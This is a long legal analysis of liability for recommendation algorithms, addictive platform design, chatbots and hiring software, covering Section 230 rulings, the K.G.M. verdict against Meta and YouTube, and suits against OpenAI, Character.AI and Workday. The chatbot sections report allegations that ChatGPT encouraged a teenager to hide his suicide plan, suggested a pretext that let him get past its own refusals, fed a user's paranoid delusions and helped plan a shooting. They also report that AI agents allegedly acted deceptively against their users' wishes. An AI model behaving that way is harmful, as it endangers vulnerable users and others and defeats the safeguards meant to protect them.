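Most of the criticism concerns the third step. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that publishers could be liable for other people's words long before the internet. A newspaper that used its editorial judgment to print a defamatory letter to the editor could have to pay damages, even though the letter was someone else's speech. According to EFF, Congress passed Section 230 to remove that kind of liability online. If using editorial judgment forfeits the protection, only services that use none can rely on it, which would be a strange result for a law meant to encourage moderation.

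Judge Paul Matey's separate opinion in *Anderson* reached a similar result while largely avoiding this objection. As National Review reported, he would protect TikTok for hosting other people's videos but not for its "knowing distribution and targeted recommendation of videos it knew could be harmful". Older law drew a comparable line between publishers, which were liable for whatever they printed, and distributors such as bookshops, which were usually liable only for what they knew about. This seems a sounder basis than *Moody* because it depends on what Congress meant by "publisher" in 1996. It would also be harder for plaintiffs to use, since they would have to prove what the company knew. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) likewise approves of the outcome but not the reasoning.

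AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* adds that *Moody* was about states forcing platforms to carry speech. Nobody in that case asked the justices to interpret Section 230. A year earlier, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court had described recommendation algorithms as indifferent to content, which is hard to reconcile with treating every recommendation as a message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in *Moody* that the majority had not decided whether an algorithm that only maximises engagement is expressive.

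*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. That matters to causation because some children would have tried it anyway. But it doesn't show that Nylah would have, and a jury could reasonably doubt that she would have come across the dare by herself. The law review article *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns of a new "moderator's dilemma" like the one before 1996, when a service took on more legal risk by moderating than by leaving everything up.

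### Judges who followed a rule they wanted to change

Other federal appeals courts treat recommending as part of publishing. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Section 230 protected Meta from a suit alleging that its recommendations had helped terrorists. TikTok cited that ruling when it called *Anderson* an "obvious candidate" for Supreme Court review, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Mulls SCOTUS Appeal In Battle Over Recommendations*.

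On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) rejected a suit by two members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Attacks by soldiers and civilians had driven the plaintiffs from their homes, and they sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a class of victims. They objected to an algorithm that Facebook adopted in 2009, which gave more prominence to posts that drew more reactions. In the opinion's illustration of their theory, a user posts a recipe for fish curry and a lie about a Rohingya conspiracy. The lie draws furious comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to post more lies and fewer recipes.

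The judges held that matching users with content is publishing, even if the users did not ask for it. They also held that Meta had not helped to create the posts, because its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya material the same as anything else. They distinguished *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which had allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving. The violence in Myanmar depended on what people had written, whereas the claim over the filter did not involve another user's post.

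All three judges then criticised the precedents they had just followed. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, thought that a company recommending content acts more like a matchmaker or direct marketer than a publisher. She endorsed *Anderson* and urged the full court to reconsider its own rule. Judge Ryan Nelson agreed that the court had "over-read" Section 230, but he wanted to wait for a case about a modern, personalised algorithm. He also doubted that Facebook is a "product", so he expected the suit to fail under ordinary product law. *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the panel did not need to discuss the statute because the trial judge had dismissed the case as filed too late.

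*Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta was opposing the request by early June. The Supreme Court has never resolved the disagreement. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about recommendations of Islamic State videos, it declined to address Section 230.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

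K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, avoided most of this dispute by blaming features such as recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay rather than any particular post. She alleged that these features had addicted her as a child and caused depression and anxiety. She testified that she had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court to end the case before trial. She refused in November 2025 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*). The trial against Meta and Google's YouTube ended on 25 March 2026 with a verdict for K.G.M.

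Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. They could hold Instagram liable for how the service was built or run, but not for upsetting photographs K.G.M. had seen there. The distinction is difficult to apply because infinite scroll would not be addictive without content. But a feature can need some content without depending on a particular post. A casino needs games to keep gamblers at the tables, and one can still ask whether removing the clocks kept them there longer.

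In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Goldman calls the distinction between content and decisions about organising and delivering it "illusory", and says plaintiffs will always blame design if courts let them. He is probably right that plaintiffs have that incentive. Another scholar in the same article replied that Section 230 was meant to spare companies the burden of checking everyone's posts, and that a rule against building a certain feature doesn't impose that burden. That reply works well for autoplay, which a company can switch off without reading any posts, but less well for a recommendation algorithm, since making one safer may require the company to examine what it recommends.

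Some reports gave the impression that the jury had found only a failure to warn. The summary of Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) mentions no other kind of negligence. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows that the jurors found two kinds. They answered yes when asked whether Meta had been negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Then they found that:

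- Meta knew or should have known that the design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, for minors using Instagram in a foreseeable way;
- it knew or should have known that users would not realise this;
- it did not warn them adequately, although a reasonable company would have;
- this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

The jurors gave the same answers about YouTube on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The difference between the findings matters because a company can cure a missing warning with a notice, whereas a finding of negligent design suggests that it should have changed the service. If an appeals court rejected one theory, K.G.M. could argue that the other still supported the verdict.

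A "substantial factor" need not be the only cause or even the main one, so K.G.M. could win even if other things contributed to her depression. None of the seven questions concerned an intervening act, and it is hard to see what that act would have been, since nobody came between the features and K.G.M. as Payton Gendron came between the feeds and the people he shot in Buffalo. If a design is careless because it makes children scroll compulsively, the companies cannot excuse it by saying that she chose to keep scrolling.

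The jury split 10–2, which is enough in a California civil case. It valued K.G.M.'s losses at $3 million, assigned 70 per cent to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, and found that both had acted with malice. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reported that the jury then added $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions. Meta therefore owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

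### After the verdict

On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She reached the same conclusion about YouTube. She also upheld the punitive damages, citing Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, as quoted by K.G.M.'s lawyers in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

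The $6 million award is tiny for companies of this size, but the suit was a test case. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports more than 3,000 similar suits in federal court. If each ended in the same award, the total would be over $18 billion. That outcome is not guaranteed, because the Los Angeles verdict does not bind other juries and each plaintiff must prove her own harm.

The companies had tried to stop the federal suits by appealing before trial. On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals without deciding whether Section 230 covers the claims. A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. An exception covers immunity from suit, the right not to face trial at all, because a trial would destroy that right before an appeals court could protect it. Government officials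 sometimes have this immunity, and Meta argued that Section 230 gave it the same right because the statute contains the words "no cause of action may be brought". The judges read that phrase as only overriding state laws that conflict with the statute. They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which Meta could raise on appeal if it lost at trial.

This ruling may matter more in practice than it seems. The Buffalo families lost before they could see any internal documents, but in the Ninth Circuit, a company whose Section 230 argument fails at the start will now usually have to hand over documents and let its executives testify before it can appeal.

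The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already held that Section 230 barred parts of the federal suits. Her position lies between the extremes in the following table:

| Court | What the plaintiffs blamed | Did Section 230 bar the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, 2019 | Facebook's recommendations of terrorist material | Yes |
| Third Circuit, 2024 | TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous dare | No |
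| New York Appellate Division, 2025 | Feeds that promoted racist material | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, April 2026 | Facebook's promotion of anti-Rohingya posts | Yes |
| Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, April 2026 | Instagram's addictive design | No |
| Los Angeles Superior Court, June 2026 | Instagram's and YouTube's addictive design | No |
| Judge Gonzalez Rogers, before the August appeal | Many features of Facebook and Instagram | For some features |

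Plaintiffs who blame harmful posts usually lose, with *Anderson* as the main exception, while those who blame addictive features have done much better. In August 2026, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review two rulings in cases about addictive features. One came in a suit by Nevada's attorney general (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026), and the other is the Massachusetts ruling (MLex, 2026). Even if the justices took one of these cases, they could rule on addictive design without deciding whether an unrequested recommendation is the platform's own speech.

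### How much the software's autonomy mattered

The important fact in *Anderson* was that Nylah had not asked for the video. No one at TikTok had chosen it for her either. The algorithm chose it, and the judges treated that choice as the company's without needing to find that the software was intelligent. If an employee had put the same video on every child's page by hand, TikTok's responsibility for recommending it would have been at least as clear.

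The line between a feed and a search is less clear than the Third Circuit's limit suggests. If a girl watches ten dare videos to the end, the feed will probably offer her another, so she has influenced the choice without asking for anything. If another girl searches for "fun challenges" and the service puts a choking video first among a thousand results, she has made a request, but the service picked the dangerous video. A court that looked only at whether the user had typed something would treat these cases differently, even though the company played much the same part in both.

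Berzon and Nelson disagreed about whether a more sophisticated algorithm makes the company more responsible. Nelson thought that personalised systems, which even their designers may not understand, are further from traditional publishing than Facebook's crude 2009 formula. Berzon thought it made no difference whether a recommendation came from a personalised system, a simple one or a person, because in each case the company is telling the user that something is worth seeing. Her view is easier to apply because a judge need not measure how sophisticated the software is.

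It also avoids an odd consequence of relying on *Moody*. The Supreme Court was discussing platforms that apply their own standards about which posts are acceptable. If a company tells its software only to keep people watching, and doesn't know why the software picks any given video, the choices express less of the company's opinion and so may not be its speech under *Moody*. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, the company could then claim Section 230 protection again because it had exercised less control.

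K.G.M. did not have to show that the software had chosen anything. Infinite scroll and autoplay are simple programs, and the people who decided to use them could testify. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, both did. Autoplay has a little autonomy, since it plays another video unless the child stops it. That was relevant because it made the design more dangerous, much as Autopilot's steering made it easier for George McGee to stop watching the road.

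A company might let software test thousands of layouts on its users and keep whichever one made them stay longest, so that no engineer ever chose infinite scroll. The questions the Los Angeles jurors answered would still apply, because they covered negligence in "design or operation", which can include leaving such a system running, and what the company should have known as well as what it knew. Malice would be harder to prove, because the plaintiff would need evidence that someone at the company had learned what the software was doing to children and let it continue.

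## Chatbot users who harm themselves or others: the suits against OpenAI

Unlike Instagram and TikTok, which show people what other users have posted, a chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer has a harder time arguing under Section 230 that the harmful information came from somebody else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies heavily on causation instead, arguing that users are responsible for what they did after talking to it. Dozens of suits now test that argument, some involving users who died by suicide and others involving users who attacked someone else. No jury had reached a verdict in any of them by early December 2026, so most of the plaintiffs' claims about ChatGPT's role are still allegations.

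### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to the *Complaint* (2025) filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was confiding in it about anxiety and then about suicide. The parents make seven claims. Four are for design defect and failure to warn, each under strict product liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and harms Adam could have sued over had he lived.

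They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, helped him plan and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it drew him away from the people who might have stopped him. When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to find a sign of his plan and intervene, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which stored personal details, imitated human empathy, tended to agree with the user, and kept conversations going. OpenAI's monitoring software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also says that OpenAI had software for blocking requests for copyrighted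 material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That allegation could matter a great deal, because in California, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint. They now allege that in the year before Adam died, OpenAI twice relaxed its rules on how ChatGPT should handle talk of suicide, and they accuse the company of intentional misconduct.

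### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed any harm on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It said he had broken the terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times, that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had looked for information elsewhere. These statements, like those in the complaint, are allegations. In the United States, people in crisis can call or text 988 at any hour.

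The more than 100 referrals are good evidence that OpenAI took some care. They may also help the family, because they suggest that the software detected the danger each time and let the conversation continue. Tesla had a similar problem with the 23 strikeouts in George McGee's car. Much depends on what ChatGPT did after each referral. If it refused to go on, OpenAI can say that its safeguard worked until a determined user defeated it. The family alleges that Adam got past some refusals with a pretext that ChatGPT's own replies had suggested, which, if true, would make it hard to attribute the workaround to his ingenuity.

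OpenAI's doubts about causation are more serious. Someone who has struggled for years might have died without using a chatbot, in which case ChatGPT was not a factual cause. The allegation that ChatGPT supplied information is weak on this point, since Adam could have found it elsewhere. The allegation that it urged him to hide his plan is much stronger, because his family could have got him help if he had let them find out. A jury can't know what he would have done, but it would have a written record of his thinking, which is rare in a suicide case.

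### The terms of use as a defence

OpenAI's terms probably give it little contractual protection. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and its courts generally refuse to enforce a consumer's waiver of strict product liability for personal injury.

The terms might still show that Adam misused the product. But California's standard jury instruction requires the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers talking to a chatbot about suicide is not extraordinary, and OpenAI had written a rule about such conversations and trained its model to respond to them. It would also be hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen use by teenagers. Lawyers in related suits cite a Pew Research Center finding that twice as many teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023.

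The order of events is also a problem for OpenAI's superseding cause argument. Adam's alleged breaches of the terms were messages, and each harmful reply came after one of them, so the breaches cannot supersede the replies. Only his suicide came after all the replies, so the argument has to rest on that.

A jury could still reduce the damages by assigning Adam a share of the fault. It would have to compare him with a reasonably careful 16-year-old of similar experience, and it would presumably hesitate to blame a suicidal child for the condition that made him vulnerable.

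### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

Courts used to treat suicide as a superseding cause almost automatically. The common law regarded it as a crime, and judges saw it as a free and deliberate choice for which nobody else should be held responsible. Most American courts still start from that rule, but they have made exceptions.

One exception covers mental illness that the defendant caused. Under section 455 of the Restatement (Second), a careless defendant is liable if that illness kept the victim from understanding the act or resisting the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant could be liable for causing an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have refrained. Adam's months of planning favour OpenAI under this test, much as Payton Gendron's preparations favoured Meta. Adam's parents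 would have to show that dependence on ChatGPT left him unable to refrain.

The exception fits better when a user has lost touch with reality. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid belief that she was a threat to him, in a suit that Fortune (2025) described as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate federal suit over the two deaths while the state case went on, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

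*Tate* also makes an exception for intentional wrongs. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim understood what he was doing. This may be one reason the amended Raine complaint matters. But proving that OpenAI relaxed a safeguard on purpose would not prove that it wanted to make anyone suffer. If it relaxed the rules to keep people talking, its motive was commercial, and the exception might not apply.

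Hospitals and jails can be liable for failing to prevent a suicide because they have custody of the person and control over the surroundings. The California Supreme Court declined to extend this liability much further in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old, and the court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no general duty to prevent his death. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot has even less control over a user than a pastor has over a parishioner. But *Nally* was about failing to help, and Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT made things worse. A person with no duty to rescue a stranger still has a duty not to harm him.

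The family's best argument may be the ordinary rule in section 449, since suicide safeguards are built because some users are suicidal. If OpenAI carelessly weakened them, doing so was careless because it risked a death like Adam's. Some courts resist applying the rule to suicide because former partners, employers and schools could then be sued after almost any death. That concern is weaker for a company that decides in advance how its product will respond to millions of people in distress.

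Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, ChatGPT allegedly adapted its replies to months of Adam's disclosures and encouraged him. Encouragement from a person can count as a cause of suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had told her boyfriend by phone to go through with an attempt he had broken off. Carter knew what he was doing and wanted him to continue. Nobody at OpenAI was reading Adam's messages as they arrived, so his parents have to rely on what the company knew or should have known when it designed the system and decided how to monitor it.

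### Why there is no verdict yet

Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits in February 2026. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Murphy paused all 12 suits until the state assigned a judge to handle them together, and barred further rulings on the pleadings in the meantime. By a July hearing, there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The litigation could last for years, and no trial date for *Raine* had become public by early December 2026.

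A basic question in those suits is whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims could fail, and the families would have to prove negligence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge in Florida had already considered that question in a case against another company. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, spent months talking to fictional characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app, before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

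In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its characters write, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She allowed negligence and product liability claims to proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

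Her distinction between design and ideas resembles the one Judge Carolyn Kuhl gave the jurors in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, but the distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A reply that encourages a child to die consists of words, but it is also a result of design, because the company trained the model that produced it.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she made no finding about why Sewell died. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

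### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. In May 2026 the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack and helped plan it.

State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where he would find the most people on campus, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). That disclosure carries more weight than a plaintiff's allegation, but it is not a court's finding. The widow's lawyers go further, alleging in the complaint, which CyberScoop quoted, that Ikner's questions "cumulatively" made it clear that he might be planning to hurt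 people at the university, and that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a substantial factor in the harm. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

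The argument against a duty to warn has good support in Florida. Courts there, as elsewhere, generally do not require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime unless a special relationship exists. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a man whom a patient later killed. If a psychiatrist had no duty to warn, a software company whose employees had never read the conversation would seem even less likely to have one.

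The widow can also argue that OpenAI created the risk by releasing software that helps people plan attacks. Florida's supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992) that people whose activities create a foreseeable risk must take reasonable care to reduce it. Under this argument, OpenAI would be at fault for what ChatGPT wrote, whether or not anyone should have called the police.

OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is similarly a good reply to an accusation that employees ignored this particular gunman, but a weak reply to a design claim. In a design claim, the company only has to foresee the general kind of harm, and developers test chatbots for willingness to assist violence because they do foresee it. OpenAI would do better to argue that the chatbot's answers made no difference, since a student at the university probably knew when its buildings were crowded. It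 could also cite the Buffalo ruling, although Florida law governs here.

### Answering a question and joining a plan

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a campus dining hall is busiest, and it says just after noon. A caterer, a student avoiding queues and a gunman would all get the same answer. No sensible rule would make the developer responsible for the gunman's use of that answer, for the same reason that a newspaper isn't responsible when a burglar uses its holiday announcements to find empty houses.

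If the person had earlier written that he hated everyone at the university and wanted to hurt them, the reply about noon would be identical, but the software would already have the information that makes the reply dangerous. A librarian who answers one question a week might never connect the threat with the later question, but a chatbot that keeps the whole conversation and uses it to shape later replies is better able to. This is the widow's theory, and it depends on how clearly the earlier messages revealed a plan, since a novelist working on a thriller might write many of the same things.

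In a further version, the software uses what it has learned to recommend a time because it suits the attack, or to suggest a step the person had not thought of. The software is then goal-directed, and its reply is much harder to describe as information that anyone could have had. The developer cannot argue, as the companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* could, that its system was indifferent to content, because the system fitted its advice to a murder.

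Tailored advice would make it easier to prove that the design was defective and that the replies contributed to the harm. It would not by itself make the developer an accomplice, because aiding and abetting depends on what people at the company knew. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let an aiding and abetting claim proceed against a publisher after a murderer had followed its manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book, and OpenAI has made no similar concession.

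The person's aim may also come partly from the chatbot. According to his law firm, Edelson PC (2026), Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini drew his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport before he died by suicide. If Gavalas could prove this, Google would struggle to argue that the attempt was Jonathan's independent act.

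### When the company already knows

The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are harder for OpenAI than the Florida ones because its staff allegedly knew of the threat beforehand. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people there. According to Edelson PC, which represents the families, OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. The firm says members of a safety team reviewed the account, judged the threat credible and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. It says the leaders overruled them and closed the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

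The leading case on such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. The Tumbler Ridge families, who are suing in California, have to persuade a judge that a chatbot company's relationship with its users is close enough to create a similar duty, or that the company took on a duty when it set up a team to review threats.

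A duty to detect dangerous users in the first place would be much more burdensome. In August 2025 OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users. If one in ten million were planning an attack, that would be 70 people. A screening program that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would produce 63 correct alarms and about 70,000 false ones. If OpenAI passed every alarm to the police, more than 99.9 per cent of the reports would concern harmless people, some of whom had only described their worst thoughts to a chatbot. The number of false alarms is a good reason not to hold a company liable for every plan its software misses, but a poor excuse for failing to act once trained reviewers have read an account's conversations and concluded that the threat is real.

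A suit over stalking raises the same issue. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her, which he used to harass her. She says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse herself, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Doe's position is close to Ruth's after Ruth complained about her landlord's messages, and the former partner's decision to harass Doe cannot supersede any careless failure by OpenAI to act after her notice.

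Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing on 6 May. A temporary order like this protects someone while a case is pending and does not establish that the company did wrong.

| Suit | Who was hurt | What OpenAI allegedly knew beforehand |
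|---|---|---|
| Raine | The user | Its software had flagged hundreds of his messages |
| Florida State University | People the user shot | Only what he had typed, which no employee is said to have read |
| Tumbler Ridge | People the user shot | Staff had reviewed the account and wanted to tell the police |
| Jane Doe | The user's former partner | She had reported him |

### Suits that do not depend on a death

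State governments can avoid most of these disputes about causation by suing over deception. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers generally has to prove that the company's statements were deceptive, but not that the product caused a particular death, so what a user later chose to do is much less of a defence.

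The eight states also complain about AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes or acted deceptively against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. A developer cannot blame the user's misuse for what a system does against that user's wishes.

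## Hiring software as the employer's agent: Mobley v. Workday

An employer that uses hiring software to reject applicants is usually using it as the developer intended, so the developer cannot blame the result on misuse. It can still argue that it only supplied a tool and that the employer made the decision. Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers, makes this argument against Derek Mobley, who says its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let his case go ahead, holding that, on the facts he alleged, Workday was the employers' legal agent and he could sue it directly for discrimination. Her ruling depends on agency law, in which "agent" has an older and narrower meaning than in the software industry.

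### Consent, control and authority

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, the most authoritative text on agency law. Agency requires consent from both sides and control by the principal, though neither side has to use the word "agent". Courts look at what the parties agreed to do, so a contract that describes a company as an independent vendor does not settle whether the company is an agent.

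Control means the right to give instructions, including new ones after the work has begun. The principal doesn't have to watch the agent work. Someone selling a flat controls her estate agent even if he shows it to buyers without her, because she can tell him to drop the price or stop the viewings. She has no such right over the baker who sells her bread, so the baker is not her agent.

An agent has authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. A shop manager told to reorder stock when it runs low can commit his employer to buying flour but not to renting a second shop. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the employer may also be bound by an order she had forbidden if she gave the supplier good reason to think the manager could place it.

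Those rules mostly concern contracts. For injuries, an employer is vicariously liable for what employees do within the scope of their employment. If a delivery driver goes two streets off his route for a sandwich and hits a cyclist, he is on a detour, and his employer will usually have to pay. If he drives to the coast to see friends, he is on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own", and his employer is not vicariously liable. Under the Restatement, he leaves the scope of his employment only when his conduct is independent and he doesn't intend it to serve his employer in any way. The driver is personally liable to the cyclist either way.

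An independent contractor decides for himself how to do the work, but he can still be an agent. A lawyer in private practice, for example, is both a contractor and the client's agent. So Workday could be its customers' agent even though it is plainly not their employee.

Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a program cannot be a principal or an agent, and "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. This is close to the mere-tool defence, but it leaves the maker's own liability open, just as a ladder's manufacturer can be liable for a broken rung even though the ladder is the climber's instrument. The comment also leaves open the possibility that a company is itself the program's user, running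 it on someone else's behalf.

### More than 100 rejections

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the facts Mobley alleges. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and had got none of them. One had much the same requirements as the contract job he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application.

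Each employer rejected Mobley once, which proves little because most applicants for most jobs fail, so his case depends on adding the rejections together. The employers came from many industries but all used Workday, so Lin compared them to a single employer that had rejected 100 qualified people like him. The comparison is generous to Mobley, because a weakness in his CV could lead to repeated rejections just as a biased algorithm could. Still, the comparison was enough for his case to survive a motion to dismiss.

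The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because alleging that Workday knew its software had unequal effects did not show that it intended them. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. Those claims challenge a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, and they do not require proof of intent. On these claims, Mobley therefore avoids the problem a prosecutor would face in trying to show that somebody intended a self-taught trading program to cancel its orders.

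### The employer's function, delegated

Mobley brought his claims under three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for race, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three forbid discrimination by an "employer" and define that word to include "any agent" of an employer.

Workday argued that these words make employers liable for their agents without making the agents liable themselves. It relied on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors could not be sued under two of the statutes. Lin thought the argument came too late, since Workday first made it at the hearing, but she also rejected it on the merits. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect people with limited resources, and had thought that an employer facing liability would quickly stop its supervisors from violating the law. Workday, by contrast, is a large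 company, and Mobley did not allege that its customers tightly controlled it.

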